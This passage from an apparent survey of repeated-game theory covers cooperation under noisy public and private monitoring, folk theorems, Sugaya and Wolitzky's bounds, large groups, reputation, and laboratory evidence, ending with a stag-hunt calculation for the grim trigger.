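If success showed perfectly whether both players had worked, p would be 1 and q would be 0, and the condition would be δ ≥ 1/3, the familiar g/(1 + g). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.59.

The grim trigger is still an equilibrium at higher δ, but a poor one. One project in ten fails even when both partners work, so they work for ten rounds on average and then shirk forever. More patient partners give more weight to the later rounds, when both are shirking. Their average payoff is 0.69 when δ is 0.95 and 0.18 when δ is 0.99, and it approaches 0 as δ approaches 1.

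More tolerant partners do better. After a failure, they can let a public lottery decide whether cooperation ends. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the lottery needs to end cooperation after only 7.5 percent of failures when δ is 0.95, and after 1.4 percent when δ is 0.99. This is the best the partners can do if they always make the same choice as each other, and it gives each of them

v = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

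The formula follows from the penalty needed to deter shirking. A partner who shirks gains 1 point but raises the chance of failure by p − q. To deter shirking, a failure must therefore reduce each partner's expected future payoff by at least 1/(p − q) points. But the project also fails with probability 1 − p when both work, so partners who never shirk still lose at least (1 − p)/(p − q) points per round on average.

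| p (both work) | q (one shirks) | Lowest δ | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Once δ is high enough to sustain any cooperation, raising it further doesn't help. A smaller chance of punishment is enough to deter more patient partners, but they lose more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the last row, the partners lose half of what they could gain from cooperating. False alarms are as common there as in the row above, but shirking barely changes the chance of failure, so the partners have to lose much more from each failure to deter shirking.

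### Moving value instead of destroying it

The partners lose so much because a failure hurts both of them. If one partner's loss were the other's gain, the pair would lose nothing from a false alarm. This can't work with one shared signal, because a failure is equally strong evidence against both partners and so can't identify who should compensate whom. If the first partner owed the second a favour after each failure, the first would have a reason to work, but the second would benefit from failures and have even more reason to shirk.

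In another version of the game, each partner has a separate public signal, which is good with probability p if that partner worked and q if not. Whoever gets a bad signal pays the other 1/(p − q) points' worth of money, and if anyone refuses to pay, both shirk forever. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the payment is 2.5. A partner who works pays 0.25 per round on average and one who shirks pays 1.25, so the extra payment cancels the 1-point gain from shirking. If both work, their payments to each other cancel on average, and each gets the full 2. Refusing to pay saves 2.5 once and loses 2 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.56.

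Partners who can't pay each other money can compensate each other with future favours, for instance by working for some rounds while the other shirks. This is less efficient, since each such round yields the pair 2 points instead of 4. But the loss vanishes as δ approaches 1, because very patient players need only tiny adjustments to their future payoffs.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin turned this reasoning into a folk theorem for public signals in 1994. Their main condition, pairwise full rank, requires that the signals can distinguish a deviation by one player from a deviation by another. In the partnership, the signals have one list of probabilities when both players work, another when only the first shirks, and a third when only the second shirks. None of these lists may be a weighted combination of the other two. A signal with only two values always violates this, because among any three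 lists of two probabilities, at least one is a weighted combination of the others. When the condition holds for every pair of players at all efficient outcomes, and the set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This is true even if the signals are very noisy, though the players then need to be more patient.

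Real cartels seem to have solved the problem in a similar way. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that producers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their sales figures and transferred profits by buying from each other.

All of these results concern strategies that depend only on the public signal, but players can also use what they know about their own past actions. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) showed that if players can send each other messages and condition on their own past actions, a folk theorem holds even with a public signal as coarse as success or failure. The limit of 1.75 in the partnership therefore applies only to simple strategies, and players need much more intricate ones to exceed it.

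### How far can patience make up for poor information?

With a given signal, sufficient patience is enough. But how much patience is that when the signal is poor? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, answered this with an inequality that holds for every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, whether these are public or private:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

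The gain on the left is what a player would get in a single round by deviating, averaged over the course of the game. Detectability is the squared change that the deviation causes in each signal's probability, divided by that signal's original probability and summed over all signals. Shirking in the partnership has a detectability of 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 ≈ 1.78 when q is 0.5, but only 0.11 when q is 0.8. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff fluctuates from round to round in equilibrium.

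The inequality holds because only the prospect of lower future payoffs can deter a player from deviating, and those payoffs can depend on a deviation only through the signals. If deviating hardly changes the signals, the player's future payoff must vary widely with them to be a deterrent. Because players discount the future, this variation must come soon enough to matter, so it shows up as variance in the payoffs the player actually receives.

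Earlier bounds of this kind grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), the expected number of rounds, but Sugaya and Wolitzky's grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Suppose the players collect signals for T rounds before deciding whether to punish. The number of bad signals varies randomly by an amount proportional to √T, so one more bad signal has only about a 1/√T chance of changing the decision. A longer record allows a larger punishment, but each round then has less influence on the decision.

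In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, the prisoner's dilemma has payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and each player's move generates a separate signal that is right with probability π. Defecting then has a detectability of (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). Call this number times δ/(1 − δ) C. Let x be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate and y the share in which exactly one does. If we apply the bound to a player who always defects instead, and add the inequalities for the two players, we get

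2x + y ≤ C(2x + 5y).

If C is below 1/5, this can hold only if x and y are both zero, so nobody cooperates in any equilibrium. C is below 1/5 for any δ below 0.83 when signals are right 55 percent of the time, and for any δ below 0.992 when they are right 51 percent of the time. If players saw each other's moves perfectly, a δ of 0.5 would be enough for cooperation.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. If the signals are public, give separate evidence about each player and are never extremely rare, then players can sustain almost any payoffs better than the stage-game equilibrium once detectability is large compared with 1 − δ. Whether cooperation is possible therefore depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, and there is no fixed threshold for patience or accuracy alone.

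### When reacting faster makes cooperation impossible

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in 1991 that whether shorter rounds help cooperation depends on what kind of news the players get. Shorter rounds give a defector less time to enjoy the gain before the others react, which the formulas represent by letting δ approach 1. But each round also yields less information.

Suppose the partners run a plant where accidents happen at random, once every ten months on average if both work and once a month if either shirks. Success now means a round without an accident. In very short rounds, p and q are both close to 1, and so is 3p − 2q. By Wolitzky's calculation, cooperation is then possible if the partners discount the future at a rate below 1.7 per month, and hardly anyone's rate would be higher than that. Their best symmetric payoff approaches 1.89 as the rounds get shorter.

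Suppose the partners sell contracts, one a month on average if both work and one every ten months if either shirks. If they review their sales once a month, p is 0.63 and q is 0.10. Cooperation is possible for δ above 0.59 and gives each partner up to 1.31. If they review their sales every three days, p is 0.095 and q is 0.010. Then 3p − 2q is only 0.27, so the condition δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1 fails however patient the partners are, and they can't cooperate in the symmetric equilibria considered here.

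In both businesses, most short rounds pass without news, and partners learn almost nothing from them about who worked. Partners in the plant can ignore these rounds and punish only after an accident. The sellers have no such event, so they would have to punish the absence of a contract, which is nearly as likely over three days when both work as when one shirks. They also can't reward a sale, because partners who work already get the best payoff available to them.

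Steady random noise has the same effect as good news. If the partners observe output that fluctuates around a level set by their effort, and they check it often enough, no symmetric equilibrium gives them more than they would get by shirking. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found in 2007 that two firms that adjust their output very often, and see only a noisy market price, can't collude using strategies that depend only on past prices. Rahman showed in 2014 that they can collude using more general strategies.

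### When each player sees a different signal

With public signals, players may be wrong about what happened, but they agree on what to do next. They lose this agreement when signals are private, because a player who gets a bad signal doesn't know whether the other player also expects a punishment to start.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses a two-round game to show how serious this problem is. In round 1, the players play the partnership game, with the actions called cooperate and defect instead of work and shirk. In round 2, each player picks G or B. Each gets 3 if both pick G, 1 if both pick B, and 0 if their picks differ. Round 2 represents the rest of a long relationship, which can go well, go badly, or fall into confusion.

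If players see each other's moves, they can cooperate in round 1 and then play G if both cooperated and B otherwise, as in Benoit and Krishna's games with a known last round. Each player strictly prefers to follow this plan if the other does, so it is a strict equilibrium.

Suppose each player sees only a private signal of the other's move, and these signals may be wrong, with independent errors. Then in any strict equilibrium, neither player cooperates in round 1.

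To prove this, suppose there were a strict equilibrium in which player 2 cooperates in round 1. Players don't randomise in a strict equilibrium, because a player who randomises has to be indifferent between the options. Player 1 is therefore certain that player 2 will cooperate, and can explain a bad reading only as an error. Since the errors are independent, player 1 learns nothing from it about what player 2 saw. So player 1 has the same expectation about player 2's choice in round 2 after a bad reading as after a good one. In a strict equilibrium there is only one best reply to this expectation, and player 1 makes it whatever the reading was. But then player 2 can gain a point by defecting in round 1 without affecting player 1's choice in round 2. This contradicts the assumption that cooperating was part of an equilibrium.

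The proof holds for any error rate above zero. Even if the readings are wrong only once in a million times, a player who sees a defection attributes it to error, because errors are unlikely in equilibrium but defections are impossible. The cooperative equilibrium returns only if the readings are perfectly accurate.

Matsushima extended the result to infinitely repeated games in 1991. He assumed that the stage game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, that the players' signals are independent, and that any signal can occur after any actions. He also assumed that players don't randomise and that they ignore information irrelevant to what the others will do. Under these assumptions, players repeat the stage-game equilibrium forever, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

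### Ways to cooperate with private signals

Cooperation can become possible again if any of these assumptions is relaxed. For example, the signals may not be independent. If both players nearly always see the same thing, a player with a bad signal can expect the other to have one too, and a joint punishment makes sense again. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, showed that a strict equilibrium for public signals survives a small chance of disagreement if players look back only a fixed number of rounds, because a disagreement then drops out of memory. Strategies under which an early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely, such as the grim trigger, generally don't survive if the private signals are varied enough, because some histories lead a player to believe that the others are in a different phase of the plan. However, Mailath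 and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota, who found versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a short memory drastically reduces the payoffs that symmetric equilibria can reach.

Players can also randomise. In the two-round game, suppose each player cooperates with probability m. Those who cooperated pick G after a good reading and B after a bad one, while those who defected always pick B. A bad reading is now evidence of defection, because some players do defect. With almost perfect readings, cooperating earns about 5m points over the two rounds and defecting earns about 3m + 1, so players are indifferent when m is about one half. In 1997 Sekiguchi used a similar mixture, of grim trigger and constant defection, to show that players can come close to full cooperation in the infinitely repeated game when private signals are almost perfect. These constructions are delicate,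 because players have to keep track of what the other is likely to have seen, and are hard to extend to other games.

Belief-free equilibria avoid this difficulty by making the other player's history irrelevant. Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki developed them in 2002. In the running example with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, suppose for the moment that players see each other's moves perfectly. Each player is in a good state or a bad state:

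- A player in the good state cooperates. After seeing a defection, they move to the bad state with probability 0.074.
- A player in the bad state defects. After seeing cooperation, they move to the good state with probability 0.096.

When a player is in the bad state, the opponent gets 15 fewer points in each later round, which adds up to 135 points at this δ. Someone who defects against a player in the good state gains 10 points now but has a 7.4 percent chance of losing 135, an average loss of 10 points. Someone who cooperates with a player in the bad state gives up 13 points now for a 9.6 percent chance of gaining 135, an average gain of 13 points. Cooperating and defecting are therefore equally good whichever state the opponent is in, so players don't need to guess it. If the signals contain small private errors, slightly different probabilities make the two choices equally good again,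 and players who start in the good state still cooperate almost all the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this method supports almost all folk-theorem payoffs if the signals are almost perfect. In 2006, Hörner and Olszewski extended the folk theorem to general games with almost perfect signals. They divided the game into blocks of rounds, so that players are indifferent at the start of each block but coordinate within it.

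Players can deal with poor signals by collecting many of them before reacting. In an example of Sugaya's, a player gets a good signal with probability 0.6 on days when the other cooperates and 0.3 on days when the other defects. One day's signal reveals little, but over a year constant cooperation produces about 219 good signals and constant defection about 110, so the yearly count is almost as good as perfect observation. However, a player who could guess that the other's count was already high would stop cooperating for the rest of the year. Players can't guess this when their signals are independent, but they may be able to when the signals are correlated. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) solves this problem and proves that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private signals, provided that each player's signal can take enough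 different values. The players don't need to exchange messages or use public lotteries.

So the folk theorem still holds under private monitoring, but it is doubtful that anyone would play the strategies used to prove it. In a belief-free equilibrium, players respond to a bad signal even though the signal is uninformative and both moves are equally good for them, so they have no reason to respond. Wolitzky asks what would happen if players had slight preferences that changed from round to round. Presumably players would then use these preferences to choose between equally good moves, and the signals would no longer affect their choices. He adds that researchers do not yet fully understand when this objection succeeds.

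Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, raises a different objection. He considers a large population in which everyone plays a cooperative belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except for a few newcomers who defect whenever defecting is among the best replies. Against the incumbents, the newcomers do as well as the incumbents do, because all best replies give the same payoff. Against newcomers, they do better than the incumbents do, so they take over, and constant defectors can then displace them. Sugaya and Takahashi had shown in 2013 that, outside special cases, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the signals. Combining the two results, Heller concludes that constant defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both the signals and the population.

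Heller's argument does not rule out cooperation when private signals are strongly correlated or when players can communicate. In 1998, Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for players who publicly report their private signals, and Heller notes that the equilibria in these theorems are stable in the relevant sense. He leaves open whether a new kind of strategy could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players cannot communicate.

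### Noisy monitoring in the laboratory

If people needed such finely tuned strategies to cooperate, they would presumably fail under private monitoring. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this with 206 people at New York University. All played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 0.9 probability of another round and g = ℓ = 0.36. Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's moves. In the other two treatments, each move produced a signal that was wrong one time in ten. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, and under private monitoring each saw only the signal of the other's move. Lotteries gave the players under perfect monitoring the same random variation in earnings as everyone else. The table shows results for the last four repeated games of each session.

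| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players make the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |

Players cooperated as much under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. First-round cooperation under private monitoring was 26 percentage points higher than earlier experiments would predict for a single play of the same game, so the prospect of future rounds accounted for at least part of it. These players coordinated slightly less well than those under perfect monitoring, but much better than if they had chosen their moves independently.

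The players did change how they cooperated. Two players using the grim trigger under public monitoring would see at least one bad signal in 19 percent of rounds, and would end up with only 37 percent of the gains from constant cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which strategies best fitted the players' choices. Lenient strategies, which don't start a punishment after a single bad signal, accounted for 33 percent of play under perfect monitoring, 48 percent under public monitoring and 51 percent under private monitoring. The most common cooperative strategies under perfect monitoring were tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and the grim trigger. Under private monitoring, they were a strategy that keeps a running tally of good and bad signals and a version of the grim trigger that waits for three bad signals in a row. The difference in leniency between perfect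 and private monitoring was not statistically significant on its own, but Aoyagi and colleagues concluded in 2019 that people adopt more lenient and more complex strategies when monitoring is imperfect, and that this limits the damage from noise.

These strategies differ from those of the simplest belief-free equilibrium, in which players react only to the latest signal. To keep each other indifferent in that equilibrium, players must react more strongly to less reliable signals. Their chance of cooperating should be 29 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 37 points higher under public or private monitoring. The measured differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private. In a separate experiment with private signals, Matsushima and Toyama likewise found that people reacted more strongly to more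 accurate signals. People seem to discount unreliable evidence, which is sensible if they are trying to work out what the other player did, but is the opposite of what this equilibrium requires.

The theory of public signals does better at predicting how earnings change with noise. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) varied the noise in a public signal, and players earned less as it grew, as the theory predicts for the best symmetric equilibrium. But they earned less than they would have in that equilibrium when there was little noise, and more when there was a lot.

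Cooperating also cost little relative to its benefit in the experiment that compared the three kinds of monitoring. The other player gained 3.8 times what the cooperator gave up. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later study, made the comparison for several sets of payoffs. When the benefit of cooperating was small relative to its cost, people cooperated more with public signals than with private ones. When the benefit was larger, it made no difference whether the signals were public or private.

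## Does cooperation survive in large groups?

Cooperation can survive in large groups, as it does in some cartels and online marketplaces with thousands of members, but it is usually harder. David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. He thought that a thousand people could not, because they would find it hard to agree on a plan and harder to carry it out, with everyone looking for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Since some large groups do cooperate, the difficulty must come from something that usually, but not always, accompanies size.

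### How much the group needs to know

Cooperation can survive in a group of any size if nobody makes mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give the example of a game in which each of N players either contributes or doesn't. A player's payoff is the share of the group that contributes, minus a fixed cost for those who do. If the cost is 0.6, everyone gets 0.4 when all contribute and 0 when nobody does, but a single free rider saves 0.6 and loses only 1/N. After each round, the players learn only whether everybody contributed. If they all stop contributing for good after the first failure, a free rider gains less than 0.6 once and loses 0.4 in every later round. A discount factor (δ) of 0.6 is enough to deter free riding at any group size.

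Now suppose that each player does the opposite of what they intend one time in ten, independently of the others. If ten players all mean to contribute, all ten will actually do so in 35 percent of rounds. With a thousand players, this almost never happens. The players could use a less strict signal, such as whether at least 85 percent contributed. But in a large group, one person's choice rarely decides whether the group reaches that threshold, so a free rider risks little.

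Sugaya and Wolitzky measure what such a group is missing with channel capacity, a concept from information theory. A signal's channel capacity C is the most an observer can learn from it in one round about what all the players did. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units they use. Separate yes-or-no reports on N players can carry N bits. A market price or the pollution level of a lake carries a limited amount of information, however many firms or households affect it.

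With this measure, they extend their earlier bound on noisy monitoring to groups of any size. In every Nash equilibrium,

average temptation resisted ≤ ū × κ × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ).

The left side is what players give up, on average, by not doing what is best for them in the current round. On the right, ū is the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs, and κ depends on how often players slip (about 11 if they slip one time in ten). When (1 − δ)N/C is large, the right side is close to zero, and players must act almost as if each round were the only one. For a given δ, the information needed to sustain cooperation therefore grows in proportion to N. The bound holds even if a mediator sees every signal and privately advises each player, so finding a better way to share the information doesn't help.

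With 1,000 players and δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)N is 10. The ratio (1 − δ)N/C is then at least 14 if the players see one yes-or-no signal per round, but can be as low as 0.014 if they see a separate report on each player. The theorem concerns orders of magnitude, so neither number is a threshold. With one yes-or-no signal and slips one time in ten, the bound for 1,000 players is larger than the whole range of payoffs, so it rules out nothing. In the contribution game above, it rules out full cooperation only for groups of more than about 62,000.

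The bound also limits only the average temptation across players. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller, who can cheat on quality, and many buyers, who have no reason to cheat. One bit of information per round about the seller can sustain honest trade, however many buyers there are.

### Punishing one member or punishing everyone

A group can come close to this limit by inspecting a few members at random. Suppose the 1,000 players with δ = 0.99 normally give each member every third round off, and inspectors check 100 members per round. Someone who skips a contribution that is due saves 0.6 points and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the penalty must be worth at least 6 points. Cancelling the next 13 rounds the offender would have had off is enough. Members who slip by accident also pay this penalty, but their extra contributions go to the group, so the value isn't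 lost.

Such penalties are limited, because a member with a long run of bad luck eventually has no time off left to lose and then no reason to contribute. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be this unlucky. Sugaya and Wolitzky's folk theorem for random auditing therefore requires (1 − δ)N ln N/C to be small, whereas the impossibility result has only (1 − δ)N/C. The gap between random auditing and the best conceivable monitoring is at most a factor of ln N, which is about 7 for 1,000 players.

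Collective punishment does far worse. If all 1,000 players mean to contribute, about 100 contributions will be missing by accident. Suppose every member is punished whenever more than 100 are missing. One free rider pushes the number past 100 about 4 percent of the time, so the punishment must take about 14 points from each member to deter free-riding. But the group is punished in almost half of all rounds even when everybody means to contribute. Each member loses more than 6 points per round on average, far more than the 0.4 points that full cooperation was worth.

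The group could punish only when, say, 250 contributions are missing. False alarms would then be extremely rare, but one free rider would also rarely trigger the punishment, so it would have to be enormous to deter anyone. A punishment can't take away more than a player's entire future payoff, so the players must be extraordinarily patient. In this example, the game would have to last more than 10³⁰ rounds on average. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that whenever players' future payoffs rise and fall together, the expected number of rounds must grow roughly exponentially with N. More accurate monitoring doesn't remove this requirement.

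Boyd and Richerson's 1988 evolutionary models also suggest that repeated cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. A reciprocator who stops contributing in response to free riders also hurts the other contributors. Suppose 90 percent of people are reciprocators who keep contributing only while everyone else in their group does. A reciprocator then has a 90 percent chance of being paired with another reciprocator, but only a 14 percent chance that the other 19 members of a group of 20 are all reciprocators. More tolerant reciprocators would sustain cooperation in more groups, but free riders would benefit from their tolerance.

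Large groups that cooperate seem to rely on monitoring individuals and punishing those who break the rules. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each member's sales. Members who break its rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can face fines, legal action and finally the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the same close monitoring and punishment aimed at individuals in the fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that Elinor Ostrom documented. They see no sign that the people there, or the syrup producers, cooperate because they fear a general breakdown of cooperation. The syrup cartel is an imperfect example of self-enforcing cooperation, though, because the government approves it and the law backs some of its penalties.

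### Strangers who meet once

In many large groups, members see what their current partner does but not what everyone else does, so each has only a small part of the group's information. The standard model of this situation pairs members at random in every round, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. We first assume that players don't know who their partners are.

Kandori showed in 1992 that even these players can cooperate by using contagion strategies. Each player cooperates until a partner defects on them, then defects on everyone they meet. After a single defection, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so in a population of 1,000, about 98 percent are defecting after 12 rounds. In a population of a million, this takes about 22 rounds. Because the time grows only with the logarithm of N, contagion can deter defection in very large populations if players are patient.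 Wolitzky's 2022 survey of this literature, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the condition that (1 − δ) ln N must be small.

But players may not want to spread the contagion. Someone whose partner defects in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting in the next round would bring them a small immediate gain but hasten the collapse of cooperation, which would hurt them too. A patient player may do better to accept the loss and keep cooperating, at least for a while. Kandori's strategies avoid this problem only for some payoffs, chiefly those where a player who cooperates with a defector suffers a large loss.

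In 1994, Ellison fixed this by making the punishment milder. For example, players can all start cooperating again whenever a public random signal occurs. The signal's frequency can be set so that a player in a fully cooperative population is just indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. Once someone else has started one, a player has less cooperation left to protect, so they prefer to join in. Cooperation under these strategies also survives occasional mistakes, but only if mistakes are rare relative to the size of the population. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake once in a thousand rounds on average, somebody does so in nearly two rounds out of three, and the population spends little time cooperating.

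In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether people sustain cooperation in this way. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 30, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0 (in cents), so g = ℓ = 1. After each round, there was a 0.9 probability of another. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion strategies are an equilibrium at these values for any even group size from 2 to 30. In groups of 14, some students kept the same partner throughout each repeated game, and others got a random partner in every round. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

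| | Fixed pairs | Random pairs | Random pairs, partner's last move shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of first game | 48 | 43 | 43 |
| First half of session | 46 | 11 | 20 |
| Second half of session | 63 | 5 | 14 |
| All rounds | 55 | 8 | 17 |

In Duffy and Ochs's experiments, players in fixed and random pairs cooperated at similar rates at first, but the rates diverged as players gained experience. In random pairs, 15 percent cooperated, and groups of six did not differ significantly from groups of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to random pairs mid-session, cooperation immediately collapsed. It rose just as quickly after the reverse switch.

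Many students in random pairs said they would cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate in a single play before they would do so themselves. Fourteen said they would never cooperate, and the other 28 gave numbers that averaged eight. Since far fewer than eight people cooperated in the rounds that followed, most of these 28 defected too.

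### A few players who always defect

A deeper weakness of contagion strategies is their vulnerability to players who, like the 14 students, refuse to cooperate under any circumstances. In 2020, Sugaya and Wolitzky considered a population in which each player has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. They proved that in a large enough population of anonymous players, almost nobody cooperates in any equilibrium, however patient the players are.

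Suppose that an average of ten players in a population of 1,000 are committed defectors. If a normal player defects in every round, the population looks as if it had eleven committed defectors instead of ten. Ten and eleven are almost equally likely, so the others can't treat signs of eleven as proof of cheating. If they punished whenever they saw such signs, they would be punishing much of the time. Defecting therefore hardly affects how others behave, and since it gives a higher payoff in each round, normal players defect as well.

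Players who recognise their partners can treat the population as a collection of two-player games and use a grim trigger against each partner separately. This works if the same two players meet often enough. But with 1,000 players and δ = 0.99, two given players meet once in 999 rounds on average, and the game lasts only about 100. In 2021, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that when (1 − δ)N is large, committed defectors make cooperation collapse even among players who recognise each other. A player learns only the current partner's move each round, so it takes about N rounds to learn who can be trusted, and the game will probably end before then. The result still holds if each player sees the latest moves of a few randomly chosen others, as long as the number of moves shown stays fixed as the population grows.

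### Reputation and private opinion

Gossip can solve this problem. If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, the information in a single conversation grows with N, and news spreads as fast as contagion does. Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition for cooperation then becomes that (1 − δ) ln N is small. For 1,000 players with δ = 0.99, (1 − δ) ln N is 0.07, while (1 − δ)N is 10.

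Online marketplaces use a central record instead, but they depend on users to rate each other honestly. Wolitzky reports that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who rated them badly. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in return. Users can also escape a bad rating by rejoining under a new name. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that a community can discourage this by making newcomers accept unfavourable terms for a while, though cooperation then falls short of the maximum if players sometimes make mistakes.

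Biologists study a similar mechanism, indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* describes the standard model, in which a donor uses the recipient's reputation to decide whether to give up c so that the recipient gains a larger benefit b. Refusals are hard to judge. Someone who refuses to help a cheat may be upholding the norm, but a record that shows only their last move makes them look like a cheat too. This may be one reason why showing players their partner's last move did so little for cooperation when Duffy and Ochs paired them at random.

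Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation by judging each move in its context. They assumed that a central authority assigns every reputation and that everyone accepts its judgment. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains what can go wrong when people form their own opinions. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is a cheat and Dora thinks he is honest, because one of them misread something he did. When Ben refuses to help Carl, Ann approves and Dora disapproves. They now disagree about Ben too, so they will also disagree about anyone who helps him or refuses to. A single misreading can spread disagreement through the whole population this way, and simulations cast doubt on whether the leading eight still work when information is private and incomplete.

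Some of this damage may come from dividing people into only two classes, good and bad. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and help both vary by degrees. Cooperation can then be stable even when information is private and noisy, but it needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio if opinions respond weakly to what people observe or help responds weakly to opinions.

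### Separating size from what comes with it

Experiments on group size have had mixed results because larger groups often differ from smaller ones in more than size. In public goods games, Isaac and colleagues compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 and did not find that larger groups generally contributed less. If a token pays every member the same amount regardless of group size, it produces a larger total benefit in a larger group, which could offset a stronger urge to free-ride. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports one-shot games in which the total return to the group stayed fixed, so each member lost more by contributing in larger groups. Cooperation was lower in groups of 20 but not in groups of 40.

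In *Money and Trust among Strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) had 448 students at Purdue University play a helping game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32, keeping the payoffs and the quality of monitoring the same across group sizes. In each round, one member of a pair could give up 6 points to give the other 12, and everyone then saw how many in their group had helped. Full cooperation was an equilibrium at every group size. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports that 70.7 percent helped in pairs and 49.1 percent in groups of four, and that cooperation declined further in groups of 8 and 32.

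But strangers can cooperate more than they did in Duffy and Ochs's experiment. Bigoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Camera and Casari in which about 59 percent cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma among four anonymous players with changing partners. That game had higher returns from cooperation and a 0.95 probability of another round. When the players could identify each other, 81.5 percent cooperated.

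In half of their sessions, Camera and colleagues handed out worthless tokens that nobody had to accept. Many students began to help only in exchange for a token, which they could later use to get help themselves, and cooperation no longer fell as groups grew. But when the person in need had no token to offer, only 13.9 percent helped, compared with 45.6 percent in the sessions without tokens. Full cooperation was already an equilibrium without tokens, so adding them did not make any higher payoff possible. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the tokens helped by making other players' behavior easier to predict. A larger group is likely to contain more varied people, who are less likely to settle on the same rule for when to help and when to punish.

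## When cooperation is one equilibrium among many, do players reach it?

The students in Camera and colleagues' helping game could have sustained full cooperation without tokens, but no cooperation was also an equilibrium. Both outcomes are equilibria for patient players in any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Greater patience makes more equilibria possible, but constant defection remains one, because cooperating with someone who will always defect earns nothing in return. The folk theorem is therefore compatible with any amount of cooperation, from none to full.

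Wolitzky warned that some analysts simply assume a cooperative outcome. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook on industrial organisation, which calls the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" and suggests assuming that colluding firms reach an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would give every firm higher profits. Experiments can test that assumption, and a simple calculation shows where it is most likely to fail.

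### The stag hunt inside a repeated game

A player at the start of a repeated game has infinitely many strategies to choose from. In 2001 Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed looking at only two of them, the grim trigger and always defecting. With R = 40 and δ = 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average, and the row player can expect these total points:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
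|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

This is a stag hunt, like the one Skyrms found in a similar game. The grim trigger earns 35 points more than constant defection if the other player also uses the grim trigger, but 13 points less if the other player always defects. That loss occurs entirely in the first round, because both players defect from the second round on. If p is the probability that the other player uses the grim trigger, a player should use it too when 35p > 13(1 − p), or p > 13/48 ≈ 0.27. With δ = 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average. The gain shrinks to 5 points while the loss stays at 13, so p must be above 13/18 ≈ 0.72.

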